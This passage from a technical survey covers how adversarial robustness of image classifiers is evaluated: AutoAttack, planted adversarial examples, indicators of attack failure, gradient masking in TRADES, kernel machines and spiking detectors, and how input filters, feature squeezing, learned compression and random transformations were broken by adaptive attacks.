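2. APGD with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
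3. FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also aimed at nine classes.
4. The Square Attack, with 5,000 queries and no gradients.

APGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. Adjusting the step size automatically removes a common cause of overstated robustness, which is running PGD with a badly chosen step size.

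The second attack deals with saturation. Its basic, untargeted loss is the difference of logits ratio,

$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{Z(x)_y - \max_{i \ne y} Z(x)_i}{Z(x)_{\pi_1} - Z(x)_{\pi_3}},$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ are the classes with the largest and third-largest logits. If the first class is correct, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give −0.5. Multiplying all three by 100, roughly what defensive distillation does, still gives −0.5, although the cross-entropy gradient has practically vanished.

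Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but two models, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13. They reasonably recommend it as a minimal test for new defences. Three of its four attacks need a usable gradient, so a rounding step in front of the classifier leaves only the Square Attack effective. None of the four adapts to the defence, which is why AutoAttack badly overestimated the robustness of Boytsov and colleagues' randomised combination. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

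### Planting an adversarial example

A stronger attack can show that an earlier one was weak, but somebody has to invent it first. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack directly. They alter the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then see whether the attack finds it:

1. Take a test image, and draw some random points well inside the perturbation budget and others on its edge.
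2. Run all of them through the network up to its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the two groups, and skip the image if it can't do so perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on the new two-class model, starting from the test image.

The test image belongs to the inner group. The edge points are within the budget but get the other label, so each is an adversarial example. The earlier layers haven't changed, so anything in them that hides gradients is still there. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer's logits to match the range of the old ones, because the new layer might otherwise remove the saturation that the test should expose.

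The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the recommended minimum is 0.95. The test also includes a random search with about as many queries as the attack. If random search does nearly as well as the attack, the planted examples were too easy to find.

The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed the test. In one case, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. Fixing this and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect score on the test, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

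For a defence with a detector, the attack has to pass two versions of the test. In one, it must find planted examples that the detector accepts, and in the other, it must find points that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector should do badly on at least one version. The original attack on one such defence scored 0.26 and 0.63. An attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

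Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One used a sound attack but gave it the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so on images the model already misclassified, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test couldn't reveal this flaw because the two-class model makes no mistakes on unaltered images. For the other evaluation, random search succeeded on more than 75% of images, and the team couldn't make the test harder.

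All thirteen original evaluations were flawed, so these results show how often the test detects a bad evaluation but little about how often it rejects a good one. The improved attacks that broke the defences passed the test in nine cases and failed it in four, so at least some of those four defences may be even weaker than the attacks showed. Zimmermann and colleagues treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable evaluation.

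### Indicators of attack failure

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) examines how the attack behaves while it runs. Each of its six indicators points to a particular fault and a remedy.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the software returns an error | BPDA, or a numerically stable loss |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more among random points very close to the input | Averaging, as in EOT |
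| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later point that is harmless | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still bring at least 1% of the total improvement | More steps or longer ones |
| Transfer failure | The example fools a stand-in model but not the real defence | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | A different loss |

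Silent success is a common programming mistake in which an attack returns the last point of its search even if an earlier one had fooled the model. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

They tried the indicators on seven defences. At least one fired for each, and the remedies sharply lowered accuracy under attack. Accuracy fell from 95% to 1% for defensive distillation, from 74% to 1% for a defence based on JPEG compression, and from 67% to 9% for k-Winners-Take-All. The two APGD attacks from AutoAttack left k-Winners-Take-All at 35% and 28%, because neither averages over its jumpy loss surface. No indicator fired for either of two models with sound evaluations, an undefended network at 0% and an adversarially trained one at 48%.

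The last indicator is the same as the third warning sign, and it may be oversensitive. It fired for all six of the robust models that Pintor and colleagues tested next, including an adversarially trained network by Carmon and colleagues. Pintor and colleagues concluded that these evaluations were unreliable. But Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, ran PGD on Carmon and colleagues' defence without a limit on perturbation size and reduced its accuracy to 0%. The unlimited attack in the first study probably got stuck where a differently configured one didn't, so its failure is weak evidence about robustness at 8/255.

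Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but can't show that a program has none.

### Can masking be measured?

Gomes wanted to measure the degree of masking with little compute. One candidate is the cosine similarity between the perturbations from a single-step attack and from PGD. If the gradient at the original image is a good guide, the two perturbations point in similar directions and their cosine similarity is high. The table gives some of the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. SPSA is the attack that estimates gradients from scores.

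| Network | Single step | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 43.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.06 |
| Single-step training, after catastrophic overfitting | 73.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 0.07 |
| PGD training | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% | 0.72 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 66.5% | 59.0% | 65.0% | 57.0% | 0.68 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% | 0.48 |
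| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% | 0.45 |

The metric separates the masked networks from the robust ones, but the undefended network scores as badly as the worst masked one because its loss surface is also far from linear over the full budget. A low value therefore suggests masking only if the model also appears robust. Gomes adds that values depend on the network's architecture, so each architecture needs its own robust reference model.

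The last two rows are a good test of the warning signs. Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation are both variants of adversarial training, and PGD overstated their robustness by about 30 points. Yet the single-step attack was weaker than PGD on both, as it should be, and SPSA was stronger than PGD by only half a point, so an SPSA check for masking would have found nothing. Gomes ran SPSA with 256 samples and 15 steps, far fewer than Uesato and colleagues had used, so the attack may have been too weak.

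With an unlimited perturbation budget, PGD reduced accuracy to 0% for Feature Scatter and 4% for Adversarial Interpolation. Only the fifth sign is clear for both defences, because doubling the budget to 16/255 lowered accuracy under PGD by only 6 points for Feature Scatter and 3.5 for Adversarial Interpolation, compared with 26 for the network of Carmon and colleagues.

Another metric, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), measures whether an attack has finished its work. If PGD ends at $x'$, FOSC estimates from the gradient there how much further the loss could still rise:

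$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\langle x + \delta - x',\, \nabla_x L(x') \big\rangle = \varepsilon\,\big\|\nabla_x L(x')\big\|_1 - \big\langle x' - x,\, \nabla_x L(x') \big\rangle$$

Suppose PGD has brightened a single pixel by its full budget of 0.03. If the slope there is +10, FOSC is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and another step would not raise the loss. If the slope is −10, FOSC is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, because the gradient points back the way the attack came. High values suggest a jagged loss surface. But FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero, so an attack on a saturated network would get a perfect score.

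Talluri's testing software uses FOSC to screen models before running compute-heavy attacks. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged did mask gradients, but this figure doesn't account for masked models it failed to flag.

Each of these checks also covers only one norm. The gradients of the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues are useful for ℓ∞ attacks but mislead ℓ2 attacks. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) attributes this to a learned thresholding mechanism that makes the loss behave like a step function, so an ℓ2 attacker can't use the gradient to work out which pixels to change. Under ℓ2 PGD, a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations even looked more robust than one trained against ℓ2 perturbations.

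### TRADES

The most practically important recent case concerns a method that many teams trust. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{KL}\big(F(x),\, F(x+\delta)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, so this term rewards the network for giving the same output before and after the perturbation. A larger $\beta$ gives this term more weight.

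*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* compares two networks for CIFAR-100 that differ only in the random seed used for training.

| Attack | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

The Square Attack lowers accuracy far more than PGD does in the unstable run, which is the second warning sign. The unstable network also looks better on the two figures that a team usually watches during training. Anyone who picks the best of several runs by PGD accuracy will tend to pick one with masked gradients.

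To see how often this happens, the researchers trained ten networks for each of several settings and counted those whose accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. With $\beta = 1$, every network had a gap this large. With $\beta = 3$ and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten networks had one for batches of 128 images, seven for batches of 256 and none for batches of 512. With $\beta = 6$, at most one network in ten had one in any setting.

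The second term probably causes the problem, because it compares two outputs of the network without comparing the output for the perturbed image to the correct label. The network can reduce this term by becoming hard to attack with gradients. In some unstable epochs, it classified the perturbed training images better than the unaltered ones, so the perturbations had stopped working as attacks. FOSC rose sharply at the same time. Some runs later recovered on their own, and the researchers suggest adding random noise to the training images whenever FOSC passes a threshold.

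RobustBench is mostly safe from this problem because its standard test includes the Square Attack. Pintor and colleagues note that the benchmark also flags a model if the Square Attack does better than the gradient-based attacks. The risk is greater for papers that report only PGD.

### Kernel machines and spiking detectors

Outside ordinary neural networks, the same checks have given one clear case of masking and one disputed case. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that score an input by its similarity to the training examples. They found these models more robust than ordinarily trained neural networks on most of their image data sets, and used SPSA to check for masking. The table shows the accuracy of two of the models on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. The first uses random features to approximate a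 Laplacian kernel, a measure of similarity, and the second is a support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel.

| ℓ∞ budget | Laplacian features, PGD | Laplacian features, SPSA | Gaussian SVM, PGD | Gaussian SVM, SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 87.2% | 77.1% | 92.1% | 92.8% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% | 83.0% | 90.1% |
| 40/255 | 71.2% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 58.9% |

The Laplacian model was clearly masking its gradients. Yadav and colleagues trace this to its features, which are waves with random frequencies drawn from a distribution that sometimes produces enormous values. A wave with a very high frequency barely changes the output but dominates its slope, like the ripple in the earlier loss example. Such waves affect SPSA much less than PGD.

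The paper reports no sign of masking in the other models. But SPSA was a poor attack on the SVM, where it missed adversarial examples for at least 55% of the images at a perturbation size of 40/255. A check that weak could miss a good deal of masking, so the result supports the paper's claim less than it seems to.

The disputed case is EMS-YOLO, an object detector built from spiking units, which communicate in binary pulses. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked it at 8/255. Ten steps of PGD cut its mean average precision, a standard accuracy score between 0 and 1, from 0.528 to 0.042. A stronger attack, APGD with 100 steps, left the score slightly higher, at 0.056. This resembles the first warning sign, but Kang and Baek argue that the gradients are informative. Transferred examples had almost no effect, an attack aimed at the spiking units' internal state worked only on this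 detector, and stronger optimisation removed more of its detections.

The last argument is the most convincing. Both attacks minimise the detector's total confidence, not its precision. APGD, the stronger attack, did better at that objective, removing 89% of detections where PGD removed 29%. The transfer result is weaker evidence, because perturbations didn't transfer out of EMS-YOLO either, and examples that rarely transfer can't tell us much about masking. Kang and Baek also didn't run query-based attacks or the full AutoAttack. Still, PGD had already cut the detector's precision by 92%, so there was very little apparent robustness for masking to explain.

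## Can filtering the input remove an adversarial perturbation?

Several of the broken defences described so far put a preprocessor in front of an ordinary classifier. The simplest preprocessors are fixed image filters. A photograph saved as a small JPEG file loses much of its fine detail, but people and most classifiers can still recognise what it shows. An adversarial perturbation is a kind of fine detail, so a filter that removes fine detail might remove the perturbation too. The defender passes the image $x$ through a filter $g$ and classifies $g(x)$, often without retraining the network.

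The filter must undo the attacker's changes without changing the classifier's answers on ordinary images. A stronger filter usually undoes more of the attacker's changes but also changes more of the answers on ordinary images.

### How the filters work

Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. For $b$ bits, the filter is

$$g(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^b - 1)\,x\big)}{2^b - 1}.$$

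With three bits there are 8 levels, 1/7 or about 0.143 apart, instead of the usual 256.

A median filter slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in it. This works well against perturbations that change a few pixels by a large amount, since one white pixel among eight dark ones is never the median. Non-local means smooths more gently. It searches a wider area for patches that resemble the one around each pixel and averages them, which reduces noise but keeps edges fairly sharp.

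JPEG compression represents each 8 × 8-pixel block of the image as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most coarsely for the finest patterns.

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2018), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tested 3-bit rounding, JPEG compression and three more elaborate filters on ImageNet. One of these three filters takes 30 random crops of 90 × 90 pixels from a 224 × 224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the network's predictions. Cropping and rescaling move the perturbation away from the positions and scale the attacker computed it for.

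Total variance minimisation drops half of the pixel values at random and rebuilds the image to be as smooth as the remaining values allow. It looks for the image $z$ that minimises

$$\big\|M \odot (z - x)\big\|_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z),$$

where $M$ is 1 for each value kept and 0 for each value dropped, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\mathrm{TV}(z)$ measures the differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose an attacker has raised a pixel from 0.50 to 0.53 and all its neighbours are at 0.50. If the filter drops that pixel, the smoothest way to fill the gap is 0.50, and the attacker's change is gone.

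Image quilting replaces every pixel of the input with pixels from unaltered photographs. It covers the image with patches of 5 × 5 pixels, replaces each with one chosen at random from the ten most similar in a database of a million, and joins the chosen patches along inconspicuous seams. The attacker has never altered the pixels in the result, but can still influence which patches the filter picks.

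Filtering lowers accuracy somewhat on unaltered images. The table gives figures from *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), which put the simpler filters in front of networks that had not been trained on filtered images.

| Filter | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.84% | 69.70% |
| 5 bits per colour | 94.55% | 69.40% |
| 4 bits per colour | 93.11% | 68.00% |
| Non-local means | 91.18% | 65.40% |
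| Median, 2 × 2 window | 89.29% | 65.40% |

The elaborate filters reduce accuracy on unaltered images more, even when the network trains on filtered images. Guo and colleagues' ImageNet network classified about 76% of unaltered images correctly without a filter. Accuracy fell to 65.4% with cropping, 66.3% with total variance minimisation and 69.7% with quilting.

Filtering seems well worth its drawbacks when the attacker doesn't know about the filter. Xu and colleagues found that a Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 0%, but rounding the adversarial images to 4 bits raised it to 84%.

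### What rounding does to a perturbation

Suppose the filter rounds to 8 levels, spaced 0.143 apart, and an attacker raises every value in an image by the standard budget of 8/255, or 0.031. A value reaches a new level only if it started less than 0.031 below a cutoff between levels. If the values are spread evenly, 0.031/0.143 = 22% of them reach a new level. The other 78% round to the same level as before, so the filter seems to have removed most of the perturbation.

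But each value in the 22% moves by a whole level, so the average shift is 0.22 × 0.143 = 0.031, the same as without the filter.

A linear classifier shows why the average matters. Suppose it has 3,072 inputs, as for a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight has size 0.02. Without the filter, an attacker who shifts each value by 0.031 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 3,072 × 0.02 × 0.031, or about 1.93. With the filter, only about 675 values change, but each changes by 0.143, so the score again falls by about 1.93. The drop depends on how many values lie near a cutoff, but it typically varies by only about 0.07. The perturbation that reaches the classifier has about twice the ℓ2 norm of the one the attacker made.

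This also explains why BPDA works so well when it replaces the rounding filter with the identity function. Averaged over many pixels, the filter's output rises as fast as its input, so its average slope is 1, the same as the slope of the identity function.

The argument fails if pixel values are not spread evenly. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are almost black or almost white. A 1-bit filter has a single cutoff at 0.5, so a shift of 0.3 can't change the output for any pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8. The filter therefore removes most of such a perturbation, and it lowers accuracy on unaltered digits by only 0.1 percentage points. This hinders even an attacker who knows about the filter, but it depends on the images being nearly black and white, which few photographs are.

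JPEG rounds the strengths of patterns instead of pixel values, but the outcome is similar. *Keep It Real* reports that an ImageNet network behind a JPEG filter got 70.3% of unaltered images right. The table shows the network's accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 8/255, with four ways of computing the gradient.

| How the attacker treats JPEG | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ignores it and attacks the classifier alone | 60.8% |
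| Replaces it with the identity on the backward pass | 10.0% |
| Differentiates a smooth version of it | 5.2% |
| Replaces it on the backward pass with a network trained to imitate it | 0.2% |

Attacking with the identity as a stand-in for JPEG removes most of the accuracy, and a better stand-in removes nearly all of the rest. An evaluation that tried only the identity would have wrongly reported 10% robust accuracy for JPEG.

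### Filters that were meant to be hard to differentiate

Guo and colleagues wrote that median filtering is probably a weak defence because an informed attacker can compute gradients through it. They wrote that a strong filter should be both non-differentiable and random, as total variance minimisation and quilting are. They also considered it a weakness of adversarial training that the trained network is differentiable.

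Guo and colleagues tested these filters only with attacks that were not designed to get past them. When the attacker had the weights of a network trained on filtered images, but not the filter, the network's accuracy with the three elaborate filters was between 31% and 50%. The perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 6% of the image's. Ensemble adversarial training did far worse under most of the same attacks, and its accuracy under DeepFool was 1.84%. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison favoured their filters, because the attacker could differentiate the whole of ensemble adversarial training but only part of the defences that used filters.

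At the smallest budget they considered, a perturbation 1% as long as the image, their best filters kept more than 60% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reproduced this result on another network and then attacked the filters themselves:

- For cropping and rescaling, they averaged the gradient over random crops (EOT).
- For bit-depth reduction and JPEG, they used BPDA with the identity.
- For total variance minimisation and quilting, they combined BPDA with EOT.

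At the same budget, the strongest defence's accuracy fell from over 60% to 0%, and every attack produced the wrong label it targeted. The identity function approximates even quilting well, though quilting replaces every pixel, because the result must still look like the original image for the classifier to work. The designers told Athalye and colleagues that the defence might be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know the exact quilting process.

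### Feature squeezing

A filter can also help to detect an attack. If an image is unaltered, the network should give nearly the same answer before and after filtering. If the image is adversarial and the filter removes the perturbation, the answer should change. Xu and colleagues call their filters squeezers and compute a score from the network's probabilities $F$:

$$s(x) = \max_k \big\|F(x) - F(g_k(x))\big\|_1$$

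The score is the largest total change in the class probabilities that any squeezer $g_k$ produces, and it ranges from 0 to 2. The detector rejects an image if its score exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets so that at most 5% of a sample of unaltered images exceed it. Setting the threshold requires no adversarial examples.

Suppose the network gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 for an image, but 0.2 and 0.8 for the filtered version. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. This is above the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14, so the detector rejects the image.

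Xu and colleagues combine squeezers because rounding removes small changes to many pixels, while median smoothing removes large changes to a few. The table shows the detection rates for successful adversarial examples from up to eleven attacks, none of which was designed to evade the detector.

| Data set | Squeezers | Detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 bit, median | 98.15% | 3.98% |
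| CIFAR-10 | 5 bits, median, non-local means | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 5 bits, median, non-local means | 85.94% | 8.33% |

An earlier note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports similar detection accuracies against the Carlini-Wagner attacks alone, 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10.

Detection rates for individual attacks differed widely from the averages. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 example but, surprisingly, only 21% of those from the fast gradient sign method, the oldest and simplest attack tested. Xu and colleagues suspected that simple attacks get through because they make larger perturbations, which squeezing doesn't fully reverse. If so, an attacker could evade the detector just by making the perturbation larger.

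In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) didn't adapt their attacks to the detector. They only raised $\kappa$, the Carlini-Wagner setting for how far the wrong class must lead. An example with a large lead lies well past the class boundary, so even if the filter moves it part of the way back, the network still gives the wrong answer with high confidence and the detector's score stays low. They also used EAD, a variant of the attack that penalises the sum of the absolute changes as well as the ℓ2 length. The table gives their results for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, where success means fooling the network and passing the detector.

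| $\kappa$ | Carlini-Wagner: success | Average ℓ2 | EAD: success | Average ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 46% | 0.38 |
| 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 78% | 0.88 |
| 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 94% | 1.55 |
| 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 100% | 2.67 |

Sharma and Chen describe the distortion as minimal, but the near-total success in the lower rows needs about three times the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The top row is more damaging for the detector because it uses the same $\kappa$ as the original tests and its perturbations are within the standard budget on average. The original tests ran the Carlini-Wagner attack only with particular wrong labels as targets, and Sharma and Chen also got 0% with such targets. Accepting any wrong label alone raised the success rate to 32%.

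### An adaptive attack on the detector

Before BPDA existed, He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the squeezers separately and then together. They computed gradients directly through the median filter. To attack rounding, they ran a Carlini-Wagner attack on the network without the filter, checked after every step whether the rounded image also fooled the network, and repeated this from several random starting points. To attack the detector, they followed the gradients of the unfiltered and smoothed versions together and kept only examples that scored below 0.3076, a threshold from an early version of the defence.

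The attacks on the squeezers succeeded on every image, except in one setting where they succeeded on nearly all, so the useful measure is the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median, 2 × 2 window | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Rounding (1 bit for MNIST, 3 for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Detector with both squeezers | 4.76 | 0.601 |

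Median smoothing gave almost no protection. Some larger windows made the attack easier, and a 5 × 5 window on MNIST reduced the average length of the perturbation to 0.61.

Rounding did increase the length of the perturbation the attacker needed, by a factor of 2.8 on MNIST and 4.4 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST figure fits the earlier explanation, since pushing a black pixel past the cutoff takes a change of 0.5. The CIFAR-10 figure is almost certainly too high. An example that passes the detector at this threshold will nearly always fool the network after rounding too, so evading the detector can't take a much shorter perturbation than defeating rounding alone. Yet the attack on the detector found shorter perturbations. The attack on rounding must have missed them, which is unsurprising because it didn't account for the filter's effect when choosing its steps.

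Xu and colleagues replied by running the same attack against their final MNIST detector, which has a much lower threshold of 0.0029. The attack now succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted, and on 44% and 24% when it had to produce a particular wrong label, chosen in two different ways. They objected that the attack could change pixels without limit and often produced suspicious-looking digits. When they clipped the perturbations to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the attack succeeded on at most 1% of images.

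The objection is fair, but the 1% is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack minimises ℓ2 length and clipping its perturbations is a poor substitute for searching within the ℓ∞ budget. The reply also covers only MNIST, the data set where rounding has its unusual advantage. Xu and colleagues left robustness to adaptive attackers for future work. They suggested drawing the rounding cutoff at random, which lowered the 68% to 17%, but an attack that considered three possible cutoffs at once raised it again to 46.5%.

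### Do weak defences add up?

Feature squeezing combines weak defences in the hope that each will stop attacks the others miss. Warren He and colleagues tested whether this works for two other combinations of defences.

One defence was an ensemble of specialists. One network knows all ten MNIST classes, and twenty others each know only some of them, chosen according to which classes attacks most often make a network confuse. Fooling all the relevant networks in the same way should be hard, so disagreement among them would reveal an attack. Warren He and colleagues attacked the ensemble by minimising the summed losses of all the networks that knew the target class. They succeeded on every image, with perturbations 81% larger than those needed to fool a single network.

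Most of that 81% disappeared when He (2018), in *Adaptive and Diverse Techniques for Generating Adversarial Examples*, repeated the experiment and required the network or ensemble to be as confident about the adversarial examples as about ordinary digits. With this requirement applied to both, the ensemble needed perturbations only 6% longer than a single network did (3.87 against 3.65).

The other combination joined three detectors that were not designed to work together. Two are networks trained to recognise adversarial examples, one from the image and the other from the classifier's internal values. The third measures how unusual the values in the classifier's last internal layer are. The combination rejects an image if any of the three does. On CIFAR-10, getting past all three raised the average perturbation from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still too small to see. According to He and colleagues,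 this was barely more than the strongest detector required alone.

The detectors seem to share weaknesses. Examples made to evade one of the two trained detectors also evaded the other 43% or 51% of the time, and evaded the third detector more than 90% of the time. Three independent detectors would have been harder to evade. These results cover only a few combinations on small images, so a better combination may exist, but they do show that a designer can't assume each detector adds its full protection to the combination.

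### Learned compression

A more recent kind of filter replaces JPEG with a neural network. An encoder reduces the image to a compact code, and a decoder rebuilds an image from it. Training balances three aims:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rate}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{D} - \beta\,\mathcal{R}$$

The rate is the size of the code, the distortion $\mathcal{D}$ measures how far the rebuilt image is from the original, and the realism $\mathcal{R}$ measures how closely rebuilt images in general resemble natural ones. A model trained for low distortion tends to blur the leaves of a tree, while one trained for realism generates plausible leaves that may not match the real ones.

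*Keep It Real* argues that realism makes such filters harder to attack because the invented detail can cover up the perturbation and the classifier receives images like those it was trained on. One of the models, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting, so different levels of realism can be compared within a single network. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet under a PGD attack that uses the filter's own gradients.

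| Filter | Unaltered | 4/255, 10 steps | 4/255, 400 steps | 8/255, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRDR, low realism | 46.1% | 16.2% | 7.7% | 1.5% |
| CRDR, high realism | 62.0% | 36.1% | 19.2% | 6.5% |
| JPEG | 71.0% | – | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| Hyperprior (low realism) | 79.2% | – | 78.9% | 79.2% |

Hyperprior's gradients are useless to an attacker, which makes the defence look almost perfect. Replacing them with random numbers gave the attacker about the same result. When the attacker used, on the backward pass, a network trained to imitate the filter, Hyperprior's accuracy fell to 1% for perturbations of 4/255 and 0.02% for 8/255.

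The high-realism setting of CRDR did better than the low one in every column. Part of the gap arises because the classifier is less accurate on the less realistic images even before any attack. But realism also helps the classifier keep a larger share of its original accuracy under attack. At 4/255 and 400 steps, the high setting keeps 31% and the low setting 17%. HiFiC, a high-realism relative of Hyperprior, shows the same pattern. It starts with much lower accuracy on unaltered images than Hyperprior, 61.5%, but keeps 11.8% at 4/255 under the best attack tried, while Hyperprior keeps 1%.

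The paper concludes that this benefit is not gradient masking. It notes that CRDR fails almost completely at 16/255 under a long attack, so the gradients must be of some use to the attacker. It also measured how jagged the loss surface is around attacked images. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.05 for the classifier alone, 0.33 with low-realism CRDR and 0.32 with high-realism CRDR. The filter therefore seems to mask gradients to some degree, but greater realism doesn't make this worse.

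That is good evidence of the difference between the two settings but weaker evidence of how robust either one is. Most of the paper's comparisons use ten PGD steps, but going from 10 to 400 steps cut the high setting's accuracy at 8/255 from 24.4% to 6.5%, and accuracy was still falling slowly between 200 and 400 steps. At 16/255, the imitation network sometimes worked better than the true gradient, which is a sign of masking. An earlier proposal from the same team was to compress and rebuild the image several times in a row. Accuracy dropped sharply when the attack used fewer rounds, which showed that most of the apparent robustness came from masking.

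Even at face value, 19.2% at 4/255 is far below the 62.12% of the leading adversarially trained ImageNet model. The filter also doesn't add to the robustness gained from adversarial training. Placing high-realism CRDR in front of eleven top models from RobustBench made every one of them less accurate.

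## Does changing the input at random help?

A fixed filter always changes a given image in the same way, so an attacker can work out in advance what the classifier will receive. A random filter applies a newly drawn transformation to each query, so the attacker has to choose a perturbation without knowing which transformation will be applied. A perturbation tailored to one transformation may fail under another.

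### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, built a defence that changes the input in two random steps. It enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330 pixels, then places the result at a random position in a black square of 331 × 331 pixels. This gives 12,528 possible versions of each image. The network needs no retraining, and the four networks they tested lost only 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images.

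They tested the defence against an attacker who didn't know about it, one who computed the perturbation for a single fixed version of the image, and one who computed it for 21 fixed versions at once. The table shows the accuracy of an Inception v3 network on images that it had originally classified correctly.

| Attack | Defence unknown | One version | 21 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, 10/255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
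| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The lowest figure, 32.8%, comes from the simplest attack, which takes a single step and uses the largest perturbation allowed. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner search for the smallest perturbation that works, so their examples probably ended up just past the class boundary, where a slight change in the image's size or position can stop them from working. The Carlini-Wagner examples had also overfitted to the 21 versions, since the network classified only 0.6% of those correctly but 62.9% of newly drawn ones.

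Xie and colleagues called an attack on all 12,528 versions "computationally impossible" and didn't try one. But EOT uses only the average gradient over a small random sample of them. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0.0% at a perturbation limit of 0.031, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten trials.

Averaging the gradients over many random draws was also unnecessary. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) ran 200 steps of ordinary PGD, each with the gradient from a single random draw, and fooled the network on every image. The published EOT attack had used 30,000 gradients. PGD uses a new random draw at each step, so the errors in the gradients partly cancel over the run. The attack on Guo and colleagues' random filters also still succeeded 99.0%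 of the time without averaging.

EOT starts to help when the randomness is larger. Gao and colleagues added strong Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.5) to ImageNet images and tried to produce particular wrong labels, using 1,000 gradients per image. The attack succeeded 40.3% of the time when it took 100 steps and averaged ten gradients at each, compared with 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps with one gradient each.

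### The Barrage of Random Transforms

If the randomness is too weak, a designer can add more. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, combined many weak transformations in the hope that no single perturbation would survive every combination. Their defence, BaRT, randomly chooses several transformations from a pool of 25, the order in which to apply them and the strength of each. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the pool includes JPEG compression, swirling, zooming, added noise, colour changes and denoising.

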